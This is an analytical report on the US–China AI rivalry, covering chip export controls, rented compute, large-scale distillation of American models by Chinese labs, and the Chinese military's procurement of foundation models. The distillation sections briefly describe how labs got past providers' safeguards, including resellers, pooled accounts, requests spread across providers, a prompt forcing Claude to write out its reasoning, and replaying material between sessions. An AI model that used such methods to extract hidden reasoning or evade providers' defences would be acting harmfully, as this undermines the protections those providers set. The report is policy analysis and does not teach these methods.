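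Russia is the clearest case of a military that uses AI in war without leading in models. Defense One reports that US intelligence agencies, in their 2025 threat assessment, were concerned about Moscow's pioneering use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones. Israel's forces have used AI software to help choose targets in Gaza since 2023. Neither case is much evidence about foundation models. Software that steers or recognises drones is usually small and specialised, and a force can be very good at using it without a foundation model.

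Language models could spread to other armies quickly, though. A third country that downloads Chinese models has the same capability lag as China. If that lag is six months, the country takes three months to field a model, and American forces take eight, then the formula for the effective lead puts American units ahead by 6 − (8 − 3) = 1 month. With those delays, a small, well-organised military would have models nearly as good as those American units use. The delays are invented, as before, but the calculation applies even to a country with no AI laboratories.

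The claim that China is the only country that can compete with the United States is partly about size and hostility. Excellent models alone would not make a country a rival. Singapore would still be small, and most of the states that could have such models are American allies. China is the only country that is large, hostile enough to worry Washington, and close behind in models. Russia is hostile and experienced in war but has no comparable models of its own, and Europe is large but has neither the models nor the hostility. If officials mean this, the claim is reasonable, but it is largely about China as a military power and only partly about AI.

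### What the claim leaves out about allies

American companies depend on allies and partners for the chips that make their lead possible. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. A country that cannot build competitive models can therefore still stop the United States from competing by cutting off its chip supply.

Allies are also customers for American companies. At an event in Pittsburgh, Sacks said that the United States would have won if American companies had, for example, 80% of the world market in five years, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. By that measure, third countries decide the contest, because the United States and China mostly buy from their own companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) argued that America, Canada, Europe, the Middle East and India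 together would make a market at least as big as China's, and that Trump's tariffs and insults had made a common front less likely. NSCAI had recommended that the United States and its allies form a coalition to develop new technologies together and coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment.

The United States may also create competitors if it treats allies only as recipients of its technology. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the satellite navigation system GPS as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, and Russia and China built theirs, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. After the June cut-off, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.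 A European alternative in AI would be much harder to maintain than Galileo, because frontier models need replacing every few months and satellites last for years. But Europe's gigafactories are easier to understand as insurance against losing access to American models than as an attempt to overtake OpenAI.

### Evidence that would overturn it

The claim that only China can compete with the United States in training frontier models would fail if a company under a third country's control stayed within 14 months of the American frontier over several releases, on tests it could not prepare for. One good model would not be enough, since companies sometimes do well once and then fall back. CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models, and running the same tests on Mistral's or LG's models would show fairly cheaply whether either company is close. A clear rise in the share of computing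 power outside the two leading countries, now about a tenth, would be an earlier sign, because developers need the chips before they can train the models.

The claim that only China can compete with the United States could become truer if the Chinese government restricted the release of new models. Other countries have models close to the frontier largely because Chinese companies publish theirs. The government might restrict them if, for instance, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Other countries could keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the American frontier every month. The US government has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models too. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the models' parameters and the machines to run them.

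## What sustains the American lead and what erodes it

Chinese companies have stayed within about a year of the American frontier with far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. They have used chips more efficiently, rented better ones abroad, and trained their models on the outputs of American models. During 2026, American AI companies made it harder to train on their models' outputs, and in November the US government restricted the chip rentals. How much these measures widen the American lead depends on what replacements Chinese developers can find.

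### What a shortage of chips does to a developer

A developer needs chips to build a model, improve it and run it for customers. The developer first pretrains the model to predict text, using thousands of chips together for weeks or months. In post-training, it refines the model for particular kinds of work, often by having it attempt problems many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%.

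With fewer chips, the same work takes longer. A training run that needs three months on 50,000 chips needs seven and a half on 20,000, if nothing else changes. Better methods can recover some of the time. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion parameters but activated only 37 billion at a time, which made it cheap to run (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). DeepSeek put the cost of training the model underlying R1 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, whereas Stanford estimated $79 million for GPT-4.

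Shortages also limit how many customers a company can serve. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone, and the model generated text about half as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. A year earlier, the company had admitted online that Kimi K2 was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW", according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. An army would face the same limit if it wanted thousands of staff to use a model at once.

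The United States has much more computing power than China, but the exact split is uncertain. Together, estimates from Stanford and the Center for a New American Security suggest that the two countries had a combined total equivalent to roughly 15 million H100s in 2025. Chinese companies use chips in Malaysia and Indonesia that a count by location would miss, and smugglers bring others into China. Mint put the value of banned chips that entered China in about three months of 2025 at $1 billion. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, a small fraction of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

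### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022 and has changed the rules many times. Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing weaker chips that complied with them. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on one of these, the H800 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

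| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Closes loopholes in the chip rules |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly |
| January 2025 | Introduces a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced |
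| April to July 2025 | Bans the H20, another chip made for China, then allows it again |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of the stronger H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them |
| November 2026 | Restricts the rental of advanced chips in foreign data centres |

Some of the strongest critics of these export controls wanted them tighter. In Welch and Schneider (2024), *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk gave the December 2024 update a C+ at best. One complaint was that Chinese firms had stockpiled what they needed while Washington deliberated. Another was that the government cut off China's access to one piece at a time, which let China learn to replace each one.

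The January 2026 rule went in the opposite direction. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026), a seller must certify that American customers have enough supply and that the buyer has sufficient security, and must identify customers who will use the chips remotely from certain countries. Sales to buyers linked to the Chinese military are likely to be refused.

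Until November 2026 the rules mainly covered where chips were sent, so Chinese companies could still use them abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in Southeast Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). AP's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Chinese firms also buy computing time on chips in Southeast Asia from Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American investigators suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China as well.

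### The limit on rented chips

The new rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 750 H100s. A data centre that already has its chips needs permission if it later starts renting that much to a Chinese company.

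Under a limit of 750 chips, a Chinese company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 abroad. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 buys about 2.8 million hours, or five months on 750 chips. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters and would take far longer. A company could also rent smaller amounts from several data centres, but the rule adds up the capacity of centres that share workloads, and splitting one training run between unconnected sites is hard.

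The rule relies on data centres to find out who their customers are, including who owns a customer that rents through an intermediary. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where preapproved buyers are exempt. Operators that were already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

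The January and November rules work poorly together. A government can cut off access to a rented chip in Malaysia, but it can't take back an H200 that Nvidia has delivered to Shanghai. If the Commerce Department approves many H200 sales while it restricts rentals, it will have kept restrictions on the kind of access it could most easily revoke.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a few days by then, so it probably explains little of the delay so far. One source blamed part of the delay on American companies' safeguards against distillation. In the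 same week, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size.

Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months and expects the interval to reach a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around mid-2027. The company reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, where the same limit applies.

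A longer interval increases the lag even if each new model is just as good relative to its rivals on release day:

average lag = lag on release day + half the interval between releases

If American models improve steadily, a Chinese company falls further behind between its own releases. If Moonshot's model is five months behind on release day and its next one comes out six months later, the company is eight months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average is 11 months. China's overall lag would grow by less, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai release models in between.

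### Huawei's chips as a substitute

Chinese developers could replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend processors. Mint judged in 2025 that Huawei had matched Nvidia's best products in some respects but made fewer chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Chinese industry still struggles to provide enough training capacity, although Z.ai and DeepSeek have been building systems with Huawei. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

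Chip reliability matters because large clusters break down often. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 will have a failure about every 53 minutes. If the chips fail twice as often, it will have one about every 26 minutes. Each failure can stop the training run and erase the work done since the last saved copy, so a modest difference in chip reliability can make a large difference in training time. Failures are a smaller problem when running a finished model, because each copy needs far fewer chips.

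The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the US government recognises the designer. Meanwhile, Beijing has spent nearly $100 billion since 2014 on a fund for the semiconductor industry, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*.

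### How distillation saves computing power

Distillation can replace part of post-training. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts. To train it on its own correct answers, the developer has to generate and check about 50 answers for each correct one. A stronger model that solves the problem half the time gives a correct answer for about every two requests, so the developer needs 25 times fewer attempts, and those attempts run on another company's chips.

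In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents published by NDTV, a former Alibaba engineer says the method is attractive because a team has to make an expensive request only once and can reuse the answer as often as it likes.

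A lab that distills another model still needs a good base model of its own, so distillation does not remove the need for chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows the updates between flagship models, while limits on computing power affect the large pretraining runs for the flagships.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That would be true of a company that only distilled. But Chinese companies collect answers from several American models and also do their own research, so their models may surpass each of the American ones at something. The Shanghai researchers shared some of Bessent's view, warning that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original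 work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

### The September advisory and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. In it, they accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data from American models.

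American companies do not sell access in China. According to the agencies, developers get around this by buying through resellers called "transfer stations", sharing pools of premium subscriptions, and spreading requests over many providers so that no single one sees the pattern.

The advisory gives few details for judging how much the companies gained, and the dates in one of its claims do not fit. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

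China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique used throughout the industry. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that Washington is applying a double standard because American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Chinese officials had made similar points to American officials at talks in Chengdu in July, where they also said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

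The ministry is right about distillation itself. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil one another's. But the ministry's reply does not address the false accounts. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillation is hard to treat as theft under American law because the company doing it receives only answers any customer could get. He thinks the stronger legal case is against using fake identities to evade a ban.

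### How much distillation explains

Interested parties give different explanations for how Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's gains to its architecture.

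Anthropic's September report, which has the most detailed published numbers, attributes nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the counts by company.

| Company | Exchanges, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
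| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to results. Alibaba made more than six times as many as Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July. Some of the traffic came from customers' requests rather than the usual collection of training data. Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, and DeepSeek did something similar.

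Sokhansanj argued in July that DeepSeek was evidence against a large role for distillation. Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek in February, against 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, yet DeepSeek was still among China's strongest developers. The September count weakens this argument but does not refute it, because exchanges in July cannot have helped train DeepSeek V4, which came out in April. A better objection is that 150,000 exchanges may be enough, since the Shanghai team used fewer than 11,000 examples.

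Sokhansanj also wrote that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained models' full hidden reasoning. Anthropic has since reported that Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, and that Moonshot got past the protections by replaying material between sessions. Reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows the steps as well as the result.

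### What the laboratories do about it

Companies look for accounts that run day and night, reach their maximum usage immediately, or change in step with one another. They can ban these accounts, but the operator then opens new ones. The agencies therefore recommend quietly making the answers these accounts collect less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists methods such as giving shorter reasoning, varying the style of answers, or sending a suspect's requests to a weaker model without telling them. A company could misjudge an honest customer, who would then get worse answers without knowing why.

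The defences seem to work. Infobae reported that Z.ai first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, found it too well protected and moved to the older Opus 4.6. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards have slowed its development and that it has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. One company's defences therefore shift some distillation to its competitors' models, which is why the agencies want laboratories to share what they detect.

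New model releases temporarily give competitors another chance to distill American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company caught MiniMax in the middle of a distillation campaign in early 2026. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Elbaum proposed a period of exclusive access for the Pentagon partly because of this speed.

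### Talent, data and electricity

Qian doubts that China's engineers, data and power stations would help it much at the frontier, though people who think China will overtake the United States often point to them. Qian gives figures for each.

Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories offer fewer chips for experiments than American ones and, by Qian's account, pay roughly an eighth as much. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

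The figure of 87 covers only people who had settled in the United States by 2019. It leaves out students who have graduated since and the many engineers who never left China. DeepSeek's success owes a lot to people trained in China, and it also shows that a small, good team can get close to the frontier. The United States does have an advantage in talent, but over a third of it depends on people whom a change in immigration policy could drive away or keep out.

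China's surveillance system and huge domestic internet seem to give it little advantage in training language models. American and Chinese developers pretrain mostly on the same public web, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Much Chinese content sits inside apps such as WeChat that outside programs cannot read, and Chinese companies have little reason to share it with each other. Post-training needs specialised examples, and China's industry for making these is at an early stage. Surveillance video could be more useful for computer-vision models that recognise people and vehicles, which might matter to an army.

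China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though it has less per person and industry uses nearly two thirds of it. Chips are still the tighter constraint, so the extra electricity would become an advantage only after Huawei's output had grown enough to ease the shortage. Less efficient chips need more power for the same work, and China could supply it.

### Why Chinese companies publish their models

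Chinese companies have published most of the best open-weight models, partly because of the chip shortage. A developer that cannot serve all its customers can release its model for others to run. Mint pointed out that Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts models, can buy Nvidia chips that DeepSeek cannot.

Chinese firms also have political reasons to publish their models. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers turned mostly to open models from Meta, an American company that could also have changed its policy. China's five-year plans prioritize technological self-reliance and encourage open-source communities. Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. Z.ai and Moonshot, which had kept some models closed, have moved towards publishing more of them.

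Publishing models also brings free improvements. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that outside developers had adapted. At every model size, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, with the largest gains among small models. Chinese developers can adopt these improvements and the tools that others build.

Chinese open models have spread well beyond China. American and Chinese researchers work with them at similar rates, although US patents almost never mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance staff discourage companies from admitting that they use the models, so patents would understate how much companies use them. Wide use gives Chinese companies influence over which tools and standards others adopt.

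Releasing a model's weights helps its developer less with the next frontier model, because a company that downloads the weights and runs them itself sends the developer neither money nor data. Taboga finds that use of open-weight models rose sharply in the eighteen months after R1, but use of closed models kept growing too. A strong free model may hurt other Chinese laboratories most. Around the launch of Kimi K3, Z.ai's shares fell 35%, MiniMax's 17% and Nvidia's less than 5%, though other news also moved the markets that week.

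### Whether export controls widen the gap or speed up substitutes

Critics of the controls can point out that the American lead shrank a great deal under them. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead in 2022, and that by July 2026 the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The estimate of weeks was too favorable to China, because it held on some tests but not on harder ones.

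Jin and colleagues found that around major US policy changes, Chinese programmers copied language-model code projects to work on them much more often than usual. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. The researchers call this an association and do not claim that the controls caused it, since many other things happened in the same weeks.

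Supporters of the export controls reply that nobody knows how small the lead would be without them, and that Chinese companies got around the controls through stockpiles, smuggling, rentals and distillation. In their view, the controls have only recently become tight enough to test. Reports of delays at Z.ai and warnings from Moonshot fit this account, but they come from anonymous sources at companies that may want Washington to loosen the controls or Beijing to help.

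China would probably have tried to replace Nvidia even without export controls. Beijing set up its chip fund eight years before the first controls, and Semafor reported that it was making AI companies use domestic chips in 2025, a few months after Washington had allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again. The controls may still have sped up the switch to domestic chips by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

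Chan expects both effects, with the gap widening at first and China becoming less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. The dispute is then about how large each effect is and how soon the second one arrives. Several observations in 2027 would help settle it, though the cut-offs below are rough.

| What to watch | If controls mainly widen the gap | If they mainly speed up substitutes |
|---|---|---|
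| Models trained entirely on Chinese chips, which Chan calls "the real benchmark" | None within a year of the American frontier | At least one within about six months of it |
| Huawei's supply | Too few or too unreliable chips for large training runs | Growth that replaces the Nvidia chips China has lost |
| Moonshot and Alibaba, which rely more on foreign data centres | They slow down and no other Chinese company takes their place | Z.ai and DeepSeek, which work with Huawei, overtake them |
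| The lag of new Chinese flagships | Grows and stays large | Grows for a year or so, then shrinks |

Comparing Chinese companies with each other is the most useful of these tests because American developers are speeding up for other reasons, which could widen the gap even if the controls did nothing. The comparison also helps separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of defences against distillation. If Moonshot falls behind while Z.ai and DeepSeek keep pace, the loss of rented chips is the likely cause. If all of them slow down, including those with enough domestic chips, the laboratories' defences against distillation probably had the larger effect.

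## How the Chinese military obtains and uses foundation models

American limits on chips and distillation are partly meant to keep strong models away from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It is hard to tell which models the PLA already uses. The Pentagon announces how many people log in to GenAI.mil, but the PLA publishes nothing similar, so outsiders rely on its tenders and contracts, its researchers' papers and patents, and companies' advertising.

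| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Part of the PLA wanted a system | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Contract award | The PLA chose a supplier | Whether the system worked and a unit kept it |
| Paper or patent | Researchers tried or designed something | Whether it left the laboratory |
| Company brochure or demonstration | A supplier hopes to sell something | Whether the PLA bought it |
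| Press report of use | Someone says a unit is using a model | How widely, and for how long |

### From a company's model to a military unit

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to defence policy, mainly aims instead to give the military access to civilian technology. It is also meant to expose the state arms makers to more competition. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their goals appear unchanged, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

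In outline, a commercial model can reach a unit like this:

1. A company or university develops a model for civilian use.
2. A PLA office publishes a tender for a system that needs such a model, for instance a translation tool.
3. Suppliers bid, and the PLA announces the winner.
4. The winner adapts the model to the PLA's data and installs it.
5. If the system works, the supplier may get further contracts, many of them by invitation only.

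Outsiders can usually see only the second and third steps, so the public record mostly ends before a unit starts using the system.

iFlytek Digital, a speech-technology firm, won 20 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other company without declared state ownership. One was for a speech-processing and translation system and another for a system to support decisions. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former state aircraft designer, went further and sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete combat drone, the TB-001. PLA units have flown it around Japan and Taiwan. This is good evidence that a private company's product can reach Chinese forces, but the product is a drone and not a language model.

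The Chinese military can obtain language models in fewer steps because the best Chinese ones are open-weight. A contractor can download a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba and build it into a military system without the developer's help or knowledge. The military then pays for the integration under a contract that may not name the developer.

### Who won 2,857 contracts

McFaul and his colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found 1,560 winners among 3,789 bidders and looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least twice. The Foreign Policy Research Institute used this study to argue that China has organised itself for rapid adoption.

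| Type of supplier | Contracts | Total published value | Average published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies without declared state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The 410 figure is an estimate from the published averages. State-owned companies won about a quarter of these contracts but received nearly two thirds of the money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state maker of radars and command systems, won 90. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state companies or research institutions with long-standing military ties. There are many newcomers, but they are small. Two thirds of the companies without declared state ownership started after 2010.

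Some universities known mainly for civilian research also took part. In *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Chin describes 14 contracts at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its projects included software to track fast-moving targets and a maritime "kill web", which links many sensors to many weapons.

The PLA bought many things under the heading of AI, including drones, virtual-reality simulators, image recognition and data systems. The study does not count how many contracts involved language models. Its coverage also ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so it contains almost nothing about the models that Chinese forces would use today.

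The 2,090 notices with published values total $535.5 million. If the other notices were worth as much on average, the total would be about $730 million over two years. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with four AI companies had a combined ceiling of $800 million. The comparison is rough because the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling and China's most important contracts are probably secret, but these notices do not show that China is outspending the United States. In 2021, CSET judged from an earlier set of contracts that the two militaries spent roughly equal amounts on AI.

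The PLA published 1,249 purchase notices between May and December 2024, about a fifth more than the 1,039 it published in the same months of 2023. The data lack a set of contracts from early 2023, so the full years could not be compared. They also exclude classified purchases and medical systems, and rely on companies' own statements about their ownership.

### What the PLA asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines the earlier step, using more than 9,000 requests for AI-related products from the same two years. The PLA asked for help finding submarines, tracking satellites, recognising faces and making deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

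Some requests clearly involved foundation models. One was for a language model to gather information from the internet about people the PLA might want to influence. Another was for a language model to spot early signs of an epidemic, and a third was for several models that would work together on video, speech, text and code. Some requests were for DeepSeek's models, although the company was founded only in 2023 and was still little known abroad. Many tenders require a bidder to have operated for three years, which would have excluded DeepSeek but not an older contractor that used its models.

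The 9,000 requests include early notices of intent as well as formal tenders, so one project can appear more than once, and dividing the 2,857 awards by the number of requests would not give a success rate. Probasco and her colleagues state that the documents do not show whether the PLA adopted the results. Most budgets were small, which suggests they were for prototypes.

The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA is developing drone swarms that can find targets and coordinate attacks on their own. The procurement documents are good evidence that the PLA is paying people to try this, but weak evidence that it can do it in a war. Press accounts are sometimes careless about this distinction.

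### From Llama to DeepSeek

ChatBIT was the first widely reported Chinese military language model. In 2024, six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described how they had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to collect and process intelligence. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, recounts the episode but mentions no unit that adopted ChatBIT. The episode showed, unsurprisingly, that Chinese military researchers could adapt an American open-weight model for their own purposes.

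By June 2025, Chinese military researchers had widened their choice of models. The American security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese military intelligence tools "very likely" used models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. In December 2024, a state defence institute had applied to patent a method of training a model on a combination of intercepted signals, satellite images, agents' reports and public sources.

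DeepSeek then became the most prominent name. Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters investigation from October 2025 that found its models in PLA tenders and patents, alongside a report by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, or find out whether anyone had fulfilled a 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. NDTV also reports that the contractor Landship claimed, in a white paper promoting its services, that its system, built on Huawei chips, could rapidly identify targets.

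The clearest reports of actual use are that China has put DeepSeek's models into military hospitals and soldiers' training programmes, where mistakes are less dangerous than in combat. MP-IDSA, which cites these reports, got them from another think tank, so they are plausible but not well documented.

The Chinese military's use of foundation models for planning is still mostly at the research stage. A college of China's National Defence University has built a "virtual commander" for simulated exercises, which makes decisions itself or approves plans that officers submit. A team at the PLA's Information Engineering University used Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark to predict how an enemy would behave, and claimed that this improved decisions in simulations. Chinese reports also credit DeepSeek with linking reconnaissance to strikes, and some describe delays of a fraction of a second. Such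 short delays are hard to believe of a language model, since even small ones took 17 to 20 seconds to reach a decision on the laptop used in the WARBENCH tests. If such a system exists, conventional software probably handles the steps that need to be that fast.

### Training on OpenAI and Anthropic models

In July 2026, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The evidence was more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked them and found about two dozen more cases. The basic finding is fairly solid because the researchers publicly described the work themselves.

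The full text, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished, describes two cases that involve American models:

- **PLA Unit 96941**, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The Chinese model could run entirely inside military networks. The unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they presumably gave GPT-3.5 less secret code and kept the rest for their own model, although Reuters describes the code as sensitive.
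- **North University of China**, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for a program that classifies social media posts, for monitoring and censorship.

Two other cases show the method with no mention of an American model. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and help choose targets after losing their connection. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on field equipment in simulated operations at sea. Both projects try to fit a useful model onto a small computer, a problem American forces also have at the edge.

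Cheung argues that the researchers are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models, which is much harder to teach than correct answers. But the two American models named are modest. GPT-3.5 was more than two years old when Unit 96941 published its paper in 2025, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation. A Chinese researcher could now get better results from a free Chinese model. The cases show that researchers could get around American companies' bans on access from China and that a cheap general model is useful for producing training data, but they do not show the PLA acquiring frontier abilities this way.

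Anthropic replied that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. It added that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI, the Pentagon, the PLA and China's foreign ministry did not respond. Beijing had already rejected the wider accusations about distillation and accused Washington of "hegemonism".

PLA researchers also worry about distillation. In January 2026 a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper on how an outsider could copy a model's abilities without access to its parameters, and proposed ways to hide the information that makes this possible.

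### The list of Chinese military companies

Since 2021 Congress has required the Pentagon to list companies that operate in the United States and are either controlled by the Chinese military or contribute to China's defence industry. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree, among others. The list grew from about 130 entities to 188, according to CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies*. The Pentagon may not buy from listed companies, and from 2027 may not buy their products through third parties. A listing can deter investors and customers, although it is not a sanction.

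The Pentagon said it listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because they are affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba said there was "no basis" for its listing, and Baidu called the suggestion that it is a military company "entirely baseless". China's embassy accused Washington of discrimination.

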